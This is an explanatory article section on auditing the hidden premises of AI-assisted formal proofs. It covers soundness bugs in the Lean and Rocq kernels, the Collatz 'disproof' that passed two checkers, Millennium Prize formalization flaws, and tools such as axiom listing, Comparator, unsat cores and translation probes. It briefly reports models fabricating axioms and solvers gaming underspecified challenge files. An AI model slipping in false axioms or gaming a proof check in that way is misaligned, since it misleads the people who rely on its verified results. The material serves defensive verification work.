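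The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the proofs than it seems. The fuzzers searched mainly for crashes and memory errors. The round-trip theorem isn't about memory, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no theorems. Claude credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. The unverified archive reader had no buffer overflow of its own either. The total of 105 million runs includes those on the archive reader, so fewer than that tested the verified code.

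The location of the bugs is more informative and matches an older result the post cites. In 2011, researchers tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimization passes.

### Bugs in the checkers

In 2026 models also helped people find bugs in the checkers themselves. In March, people found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with Claude's help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in Lean's kernel in July. A malicious program could use the bug to get a proof of any statement accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already do this in cruder ways, so the bug created no new danger for users who check untrusted proofs in the recommended way.

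A more serious bug became known a few days later. According to the Collatz conjecture, you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

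On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's maintainers posted a fix within an hour, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. According to their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel had failed to check some of the arguments in one complicated kind of type definition. Lean's front end, which processes what users write, does check them, but the disproof bypassed the front end by sending the definition directly to the kernel. An honest proof written in the usual way would therefore not have triggered the bug. The maintainers describe the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying logic.

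nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which nanoda's developer had fixed a week before the report about Lean. The disproof exploited both. A second checker therefore gives little protection against somebody who knows a bug in each. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its code for such definitions is a port of the kernel's.

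Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. Neither explanation has been tested.

Kumar knew that the disproof was invalid. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the disproof helped to launch a company that uses Candle, a rival checker that Kumar co-wrote and that has itself been verified. Reviewers, including Claude, could see that the disproof was a cheat. The episode therefore shows that a false proof can pass two checkers, but not that it can fool an expert who reads it. The post describes a $256 bet between its two authors on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass Lean's recommended checks and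 still take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed.

The search for similar bugs continued after the fix. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the August 10 release, lists twelve changes to the kernel and its surroundings. Five of them fix soundness problems, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five problems affected even users of comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors, unless those users also ran an external checker. The notes for the Collatz fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advise people who check possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

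Lean gets a lot of attention, and a checker that nobody attacks will have few reported bugs, so Lean's bug reports don't show that it is less reliable than its competitors. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the Collatz episode, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

SMT solvers also have bugs. Besides the defects that Philipp's project found, TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports one in cvc5, which engineers use to verify zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The bug, a misplaced overflow check, could have invalidated those verification results. TBTL found it while testing its own verifier and fixed it.

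### A compiler among the axioms

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published, as a joke, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean, with the blue check marks. The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom.

The axiom came from `native_decide`, a Lean tactic that proves a statement by compiling and running a test for it. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the result enters the proof as an axiom. Accepting that axiom adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

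Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch between the mathematical definition of a Lean function and its compiled code. The function extracts part of a string. For an astronomically large position, the definition returns the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the result was empty, while `native_decide`, which runs compiled code, proved that it was not. Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction.

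The company found the flaw while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the mismatch between the definition and the compiled code within five days.

The proof relied on the false premise that compiled code always matches its definition. The premise held for every string position a normal program would use, and random tests would probably have missed the exception. The proof's list of axioms showed that it depended on `native_decide`, but the check marks alone did not.

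### What the Navier–Stokes theorem states

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. A system of AI agents found the argument in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. Nobody has reported a checker bug or a suspicious axiom in the proof.

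Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one mathematicians set out to prove.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's official Navier–Stokes problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Statements A and B are that smooth solutions always exist, A for infinite space and B for space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that smooth solutions sometimes don't exist in those same two settings. OpenAI's Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, presents its two theorems as C and D. Its theorem for C is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

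A reader has to check the definitions behind several of those words. If the formal definition of a smooth force is too loose, the theorem is easier than the real problem. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already constructed singularities with less smooth forces, so the prize problem differs from their earlier work in requiring a smooth one. The theorem could also be too easy if the definition of a solution is too strict. In the extreme case, no function could qualify as a solution, and the theorem would be true regardless of how fluids behave.

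*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the seven prize problems, includes a record of its past errors. In April 2026 its maintainers closed a loophole in the Navier–Stokes statement involving a vacuous domain. In September they corrected its smoothness condition and stopped requiring the equations to hold at time zero, where the statement's derivative has no proper meaning.

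Another error came from combining the four statements into one goal, "A, B, C or D". Statement A is that every smooth starting state, with no outside force, leads to a solution that stays smooth forever. If A is false, some smooth starting state has no such solution, and that state with a force of zero is an example of the breakdown in C. So either A or C must be true, and the combined goal can be proved without establishing anything about fluids. The maintainers removed the goal in June, but it reappeared in July and they had to remove it again in September.

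Some of the other problems had worse faults. In the formal version of P versus NP, every decision problem counted as belonging to NP. An axiom in the Yang–Mills problem was contradictory. The Hodge conjecture was vacuously true because, under the formal definitions, the geometric objects it describes could not contain any points. Kevin Buzzard contributed a Lean proof of this fault. The maintainers no longer accept proofs of the Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as solutions.

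None of this is evidence of an error in OpenAI's theorem. The announcement doesn't say who compared the formal statement with the Clay Institute's text, or how. The repository's files for rechecking the proof with comparator don't show this either. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* is another Lean version of the four statements. A Lean proof that OpenAI's theorem implies DeepMind's version of C or D would show that the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's wording, though both versions could still contain the same mistake.

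The mismatch between OpenAI's written proof and its Lean proof, mentioned in the first section, is a separate issue. Bastounis and colleagues document two examples, without taking a position on whether the written argument is correct. One is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a certain function. The written version requires four extra derivatives of the input and the Lean version requires five, which makes the Lean result weaker. The other is a bound on a term involving pressure, which differs between the two proofs in both its formula and its method of proof. The Lean versions are enough for the final theorem. But Lean never checked the four-derivative lemma, so a mathematician who wanted to use it in other work could not rely on the Lean proof.

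*Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (November 2026), which studies a related equation, is more explicit about these limits. According to the paper, Lean verified its three theorems but not every intermediate estimate, and the formal proof differs from the written one in several places. The formalization also exposed errors or missing conditions in the text, which the paper now corrects. AI-assisted audits compared the formal statements of two of the theorems with the manuscript, but no outside person has reviewed the formal development.

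## Methods for auditing premises supplied by a model

### Listing what a proof assumes

An audit starts with a list of the proof's unproved premises, which proof assistants can print automatically. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists every axiom the theorem uses, directly or through earlier theorems. According to Lean's manual, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are the three standard axioms. `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and a name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code, as the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Any other name is an axiom that somebody added.

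For the earlier proof that Rex barks, the list contains `premise1` and `premise2`. It also contains the vocabulary, because that example declares the vocabulary as axioms too. If the model had instead added `extra : Barks Rex` as an axiom and used it as the proof, the list would contain `extra` but neither premise.

`#print axioms` also finds gaps that the editor's check marks don't reveal, since the marks appear even when an earlier theorem relies on `sorry`. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, reports that some of the proofs in DeepSeek's paper on Prover-V2 were false because of a bug in an old version of Lean. When a certain search tactic failed, Lean sometimes filled the gap with `sorry` without warning. The command would have exposed those proofs.

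Other proof assistants have similar commands. Rocq's `Print Assumptions`, described in the manual's chapter *Vernacular commands*, lists axioms and reports any safety checks that the author switched off. Isabelle lets outside tools contribute theorems through an "oracle", a function that can turn any statement into a theorem without proof. The kernel doesn't check the result, but it records which theorems depend on it. Unfinished proofs also count as oracle calls, and the command `thm_oracles` prints them all. In HOL, a related proof assistant, the function `mk_oracle_thm` attaches a tag to such a theorem, and every theorem derived from it inherits the tag. An engineer could connect a language model in the same way, and all results that used its answers would then carry its tag.

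A project can run these checks on every build. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* stores the expected axiom list for each of its 56 definitions and theorems, and the build fails if any list changes.

That project also shows the main gap in the method. Its theorems rely on one unproved assumption about the world, that an outside service truthfully reports what the players of a game intend. This assumption is part of an interface that the theorems take as input, not an axiom, so the printed lists contain only standard axioms. The list for the earlier theorem `smuggled`, which assumes its own conclusion as a hypothesis, would also contain no nonstandard axioms. A reader can find such assumptions only by reading the theorem's statement.

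### Checking that the theorem is the one requested

Even a theorem's printed statement can mislead. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that redefines the plus sign for natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean built the file without errors and listed no unexpected axioms, but the printed theorem looked like a false statement about addition. Code in a Lean file can also change how `#print axioms` behaves.

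Rute proposed an official tool that would compare a submitted theorem with a trusted reference, and Lean's developers have since built one. Lean's *Comparator* works with two files. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and the model supplies a "solution" file with the same theorem and a real proof. Comparator then

- builds both files in a sandbox, where malicious code can do little harm, and exports the results,
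- checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use,
- checks that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, and
- runs the exported proof through the kernel.

Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends Comparator whenever a proof might be malicious.

Comparator could have prevented the fabricated axioms in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. If a challenge file had stated the premises as hypotheses of the theorem and permitted only the three standard axioms, Comparator would have rejected every proof that used an added axiom.

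Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which makes them easy to game. In an example from Lean, the task is to give a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence trivial. A person or another program has to check such answers.

Running several kernels reduces the risk from bugs in any one of them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official one. The new checker ran 20% to 50% slower than the official one and could check all of Mathlib. Lean now ships with five kernels, two of them verified and one partially verified, and Comparator's `--paranoid` option checks a proof with several. A bug common to all of them would still let a false proof through. Different bugs can also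 have this effect, as when the Collatz "disproof" passed two checkers by exploiting two different bugs.

Comparator also depends on the challenge file being correct. In the *Standards* discussion, Timothy Chow points out that even with a cooperative author, an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint. Chow considers famous open problems more tractable. The community can examine one formal statement of such a problem and reuse it, though the Millennium Prize statements have needed repeated corrections.

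### Four tiers of assumptions

Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. But axioms differ a great deal in how much doubt they add. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, ranks them in four tiers, from most to least trustworthy:

| Tier | Example | Can a proof replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lean's standard axioms | `propext` | No, they are the accepted starting point |
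| 2. Known mathematics that the library lacks in the right form | The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Yes |
| 3. Cryptographic assumptions | Nobody can find two files with the same hash | Yes, according to Koomullil |
| 4. Judgments by models or people | A model correctly labels which passages support a claim | No |

The answer for the third tier is too optimistic. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Formalizing a hash function in Lean would define how to compute the fingerprint, but nobody has proved that two files with the same fingerprint are hard to find. A careless version of this assumption, such as an axiom that no two files share a fingerprint, would be false because there are more possible files than fingerprints. Adding that axiom would make every statement provable.

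Judgments in the fourth tier are permanent assumptions, because proving them would require a formal theory of what natural language means. Koomullil proposes that whoever runs the system record what each one asserts, the evidence for it, the inputs it covers and how often to retest it. Such a record supports a statistical guarantee. For the model that labels passages, the evidence would be its agreement with expert labels on documents from the same field, measured monthly and after any change to the model or documents.

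A proof that uses no axioms can also give false reassurance. Koomullil built a system that checks an agent's file operations against formal conditions, such as "the user owns this file". Its safety theorems use no axioms, not even the standard ones. In a test with injected unsafe actions, the system blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through because the human-written conditions were incomplete.

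### Finding the premises a proof needs

A model that formalizes a long document may produce far more premises than any one conclusion requires. Suppose it extracts these twelve from a shop's policies and an order record:

1. Orders above 100 euros ship free within the EU.
2. This order comes to 120 euros.
3. This order goes to Lisbon.
4. Lisbon is in the EU.
5. All other orders cost 5 euros to ship.
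6. Orders leave the warehouse within two days.
7. Customers can return any item except sale items.
8. Customers cannot return sale items.
9. This order contains a sale item.
10. Refunds take up to 14 days.
11. Gift cards never expire.
12. The customer paid by card.

The conclusion is that this order ships free. An SMT solver receives the twelve premises and the negation of the conclusion, and returns "unsatisfiable". Many solvers can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. Here, premises 1 to 4 and the negated conclusion are enough to produce a contradiction.

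A solver's core may include formulas that aren't needed. A deletion test removes them by taking out one premise at a time and running the solver again. The verdict is still "unsatisfiable" without "gift cards never expire", so that premise stays out. When the test takes out "this order comes to 120 euros", the solver finds a counterexample, such as an order of 50 euros, so the test puts that premise back. After twelve runs, only the four needed premises remain.

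The reviewer now has to check four statements instead of twelve. If those four are true, the order ships free even if gift cards do expire. The order's total and destination are in the shop's database, and anybody can look up whether Lisbon is in the EU. Only the shipping rule has to be compared with the policy document.

Reviewers need to check only the four premises the proof uses, but until they do, the risk estimate should cover all twelve. If each premise has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 12% for all twelve and 4% for the four. The search could have used any of the twelve, so because of the selection effect described earlier, 12% is the safe figure until somebody has checked the four.

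A conclusion can have more than one core. If the policies also said that members never pay for shipping, and the customer were a member, those two premises would be enough to prove the conclusion. The order of the deletions determines which core the deletion test finds. The reviewer needs only one core whose premises are all true, and can choose whichever is easiest to check.

When the premises describe a program, its input conditions are a good place to start an audit. In Lahiri's experiments, most wrong verdicts came from input conditions that the model had inferred incorrectly.

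Lean's axiom list is somewhat like a core, because it leaves out axioms the proof never uses. It can still include unnecessary ones, since a proof may use an axiom that another proof would avoid. Deleting an axiom and searching for another proof can reveal that the axiom is unnecessary, but a failed search doesn't show that it is necessary.

### Contradictions and vacuous proofs

If the model had dropped the exception in premise 7, leaving "customers can return any item", the premise would contradict premise 8, because the order contains a sale item. The solver could then use the three premises about returns to prove both that shipping is free and that it is not.

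To detect contradictory premises, the auditor deletes the negated conclusion and runs the solver on the premises alone. The solver should return "satisfiable", with an example in which all the premises hold. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the unsatisfiable core contains the conflicting premises, at least one of which must be wrong. The check can therefore expose a mistranslation that someone reviewing only premises 1 to 4 would miss.

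The auditor has to run the check wherever the proof uses a premise. The false premise x < n from the earlier loop, for example, would pass at the start of the loop but fail at the end of the program.

A consistency check can pass a false premise. For example, a rule granting free shipping can be consistent even if the shop charges shipping on every order. Solvers also sometimes return "unknown", and no algorithm can decide consistency for every set of Lean axioms. If the premise describes code that the auditor can run, fuzzing tests it more directly.

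In a proof assistant, the author can instead prove that some example satisfies the assumptions. The *Axiom-Audited* project tests its assumption about truthful reports by constructing one service that satisfies it, which shows that the assumption can be met, and one that violates it, which shows that the assumption rules something out. A specification also needs to be tested for whether it rules anything out, as SpecRL did with wrong outputs and SWE-PROOF did with altered programs.

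### Round-trip translation

None of these methods can check whether a formal premise means the same as its source. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test this by having a model translate a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Each step is a separate call with no memory of the others. An SMT solver then looks for a situation in which the two formulas disagree. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

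They tried this on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 66% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and the set. When a rule failed, a model diagnosed which of the three translations had changed the meaning and repaired it, for up to three rounds. This raised the pass rate to between 78% and 86%. With GPT-5.2 translating and Claude diagnosing, the pass rate reached 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

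Passing is weaker evidence than it may seem because the check can miss omissions, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If the first formula for the earlier parental-leave rule drops "full-time", its English translation won't mention full-time work either, so the second formula will match the first.

The process never returns to the original text after the first step, so if the later two translations are perfect, every rule passes, however wrong the first translation was. The solver's comparison therefore mainly tests the later steps. Claude's diagnoses of its own failures traced only 25% of traffic cases and 32% of wildlife cases to the first translation. Translating the original sentence several times, as the AWS service does, avoids this weakness, though the translations can still share a misreading.

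To test whether passing rules are more faithful, Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model compare the original English with the back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if this model found the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After repair, failing rules had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones, depending on the model and the set.

However, far more rules passed than failed, so about 70% of the drifted rules had passed the check. The published percentages work out to 57 drifted rules among the 378 that passed and 23 among the 75 that failed, counting each rule once per model. Some of the drifted rules may be false alarms by the small model, which is not specialized in legal text. A failed round trip is a reason to examine a rule more closely, but rules that pass still need review.

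### Probing what a statement implies

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a Lean translation by checking what follows from it. For example, every continuous function f on a compact set (such as a closed interval) reaches a maximum, which means there is a single point x where f(x) ≥ f(y) for every point y. A mistranslation might swap the order of the quantifiers and state that for every y there is an x where f(x) ≥ f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y.

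A language model reads the English statement of the theorem and writes "probes", which are statements that should or should not follow from the theorem. One probe might be that f has an upper bound on the set. Lean tries for up to 30 seconds to derive each probe from the Lean translation. To find better probes, the system creates wrong versions of the English statement, for example by dropping a hypothesis, and prompts the model for probes that distinguish the original from each wrong version.

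The test set contains more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements. The detector caught 89.6% of the wrong translations and falsely flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, a language-model judge caught 63.3% of the wrong translations. The detector was weakest on statements with a changed type, such as whole numbers in place of real numbers, and caught 66% of those.

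If those rates held for real translations, of which 19.4% were wrong in one of the paper's samples, about 2.5% of the accepted translations would be wrong. But the test favors the detector, because fixed rules created the wrong translations by introducing four kinds of error, and the system designs its probes to detect those four. Better evidence that the method is useful comes from 384 translations written by a language model. On these, the detector's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81, and the language-model judge scored 0.58.

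The theory behind it is much weaker. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if it can be proved equivalent to an acceptable one using Lean's library. But any two provable theorems are equivalent, because a true statement implies every other true statement. The swapped version of the maximum theorem is provable, so it counts as faithful. The upper-bound probe also follows from it, since the probe can be proved from the library on its own. The detector can work in practice only because of the time limit. Deriving the probe from the right theorem is often quick, while proving it from scratch may take too long.

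The paper also has a learning theorem, which says how many probes are enough. Suppose that for every wrong statement the translator can produce, a random probe exposes the error with probability at least α₀. Then with

k ≥ (1/α₀) ln(1/(δε))

probes, the detector classifies at least a share 1 − ε of translations correctly, with probability 1 − δ. For α₀ = 0.31 and δ = ε = 0.05, this gives 20 probes.

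The argument depends mainly on the assumption that one α₀ works for *every* wrong statement, and the paper's results cast doubt on it. The estimated rate for changed types is 0.31. If only 8 of the 32 probes targeted that kind of error, all 8 would miss it with probability 0.69⁸, or about 5%, but the detector missed 34% of these errors. Either some of them are much harder to expose than others, as with the hard problems in the section on the 4/δ bound, or one revealing probe is often not enough to trigger an alarm.

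The probes always miss some errors. One test sentence was "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. No probe exposed the change. The monoid version is false, though Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention. One counterexample is the function that maps a pair of natural numbers (a, b) to a + b. It sends only (0, 0) to 0, so its kernel is trivial, yet it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. A separate check that compares the types in the statement flagged the translation.

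The bounds also assume that Lean can always settle a probe. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that it fails on about 7% of the probes it could in principle prove, so they subtract 0.07 from the guaranteed probability of detection for each probe. With 32 probes, they subtract a total of 2.24, which puts the guaranteed probability below zero.

A language model can also audit translations directly. *Technical Report for AI4Math-2026 Track 1* (Vu, Nguyen and Luong, 2026) describes a system that judges a Lean translation, locates the error and proposes a correction. Its verdicts had an F1 score of 0.73, and its overall score, which also covers locating and classifying the errors, was 0.34. A system with these scores can help a reviewer but can't replace one.

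### Recording evidence for and against a premise

A premise such as "this outside component rejects forged requests" may have no formal test. Mitchell and Wang propose recording the evidence in a structured form instead of asking a model for a single verdict. Each claim gets one grade for supporting evidence and one for refuting evidence, and each grade is absent, weak or strong. The nine possible pairs form a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two entries can be combined. For example, combining (weak, absent) with (absent, strong) gives (weak, strong), meaning weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it.

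Their example is the payment handler, with invented components. After a general reading of the parser's documentation, the model records weak support for the claim that the parser is safe. It then finds that the code that makes the payment never validates the fields it uses, and that the signature component's documentation doesn't guarantee coverage of everything the handler needs. These findings trigger a more specific search on the parser, which produces strong evidence against that claim. The grades stop changing after twelve steps, with strong evidence against the overall security goal. The system stores the documents and observations behind each grade so a reviewer can check them.

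The process must end because grades only go up and each claim can rise at most four times, so the seven claims in the example allow at most 28 rises. But a mistaken "strong" is also permanent. If the model applied a security warning to the wrong version of the parser, later evidence could raise the other grade but could not lower the mistaken one.

Mitchell and Wang have not yet implemented or evaluated the proposal. In the closest available test, Koomullil used a simpler two-sided record to check answers to quiz questions. For each claim in an answer, a model judged how far the source documents supported it and how far they contradicted it. The system blocked all 264 answers with an inserted error and 6.4% of 203 unaltered ones. With a stricter requirement for support, taken from an earlier version of the study's plan, it blocked 22.7% of the unaltered answers. A rule that considered only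 contradictions did about as well as the full system, blocking 97.7% of the altered answers and 4.4% of the unaltered ones.

### Proving more and assuming less

An assumption no longer needs an audit once someone proves it. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Verus. Each item in such a list records the items immediately before and after it. The version they verified stores the items in an array, so these links are array positions.

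Claude's first version contained 75 `assume` statements, and the number fell to 11 over several phases. Stating that the links never form a cycle, and proving five new lemmas, removed 17. Claude removed another 44 mostly by saving facts while they were still available to the solver, under names that exist only in the proof and not in the running program. Direct examples removed the other 3. The work took hours of model time, and a person had to point out what Claude had left out.

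The 11 remaining assumptions all cover the same gap in the proof. The specification describes the list as a mathematical sequence, and the proof must show that following the links n times leads to the right item in that sequence. Neither Claude nor the available lemmas could establish this. The number of assumptions fell by 85%, but the remaining ones are an essential part of the claim that the program implements a list.

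Counts are also hard to compare between specifications, because a weaker specification needs fewer assumptions when there is less to prove. An earlier version that Antoneac and colleagues wrote by hand had only 9 `assume` statements and 3 unproved lemmas, but its specification covered little more than whether positions were within the array. Claude's had twelve conditions on the list's structure.

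### Comparison of the methods

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom listing | Missing proofs, added axioms | Hypotheses in the statement, misleading definitions, whether an axiom is true | Exact for honest files |
| Comparator with several kernels | Changed statements, forbidden axioms, bugs in a single kernel | Errors in the challenge file, bugs common to all kernels | No error rate published |
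| Cores and deletion tests | Premises that the conclusion doesn't need | Whether the remaining premises are true | 12 premises reduced to 4 in the invented example |
| Contradiction and vacuity checks | Premises that conflict, specifications that demand nothing | False premises that are consistent | Exact when the solver gives a verdict |
| Round-trip translation | Formulas whose meaning changes in retranslation | Conditions lost in the first translation | Failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often; about 15% of passing rules had drifted |
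| Probes | Many dropped hypotheses and swapped quantifiers | A third of changed types, some differences of convention | 89.6% caught with 3.0% false alarms, on artificial errors |
| Evidence lattice | Conflicting evidence that a single verdict would hide | Evidence the model misreads or never finds | None |
| Proving assumptions | Assumptions that turn out to be provable | Weaknesses in the specification | 75 assumptions reduced to 11 on one program |
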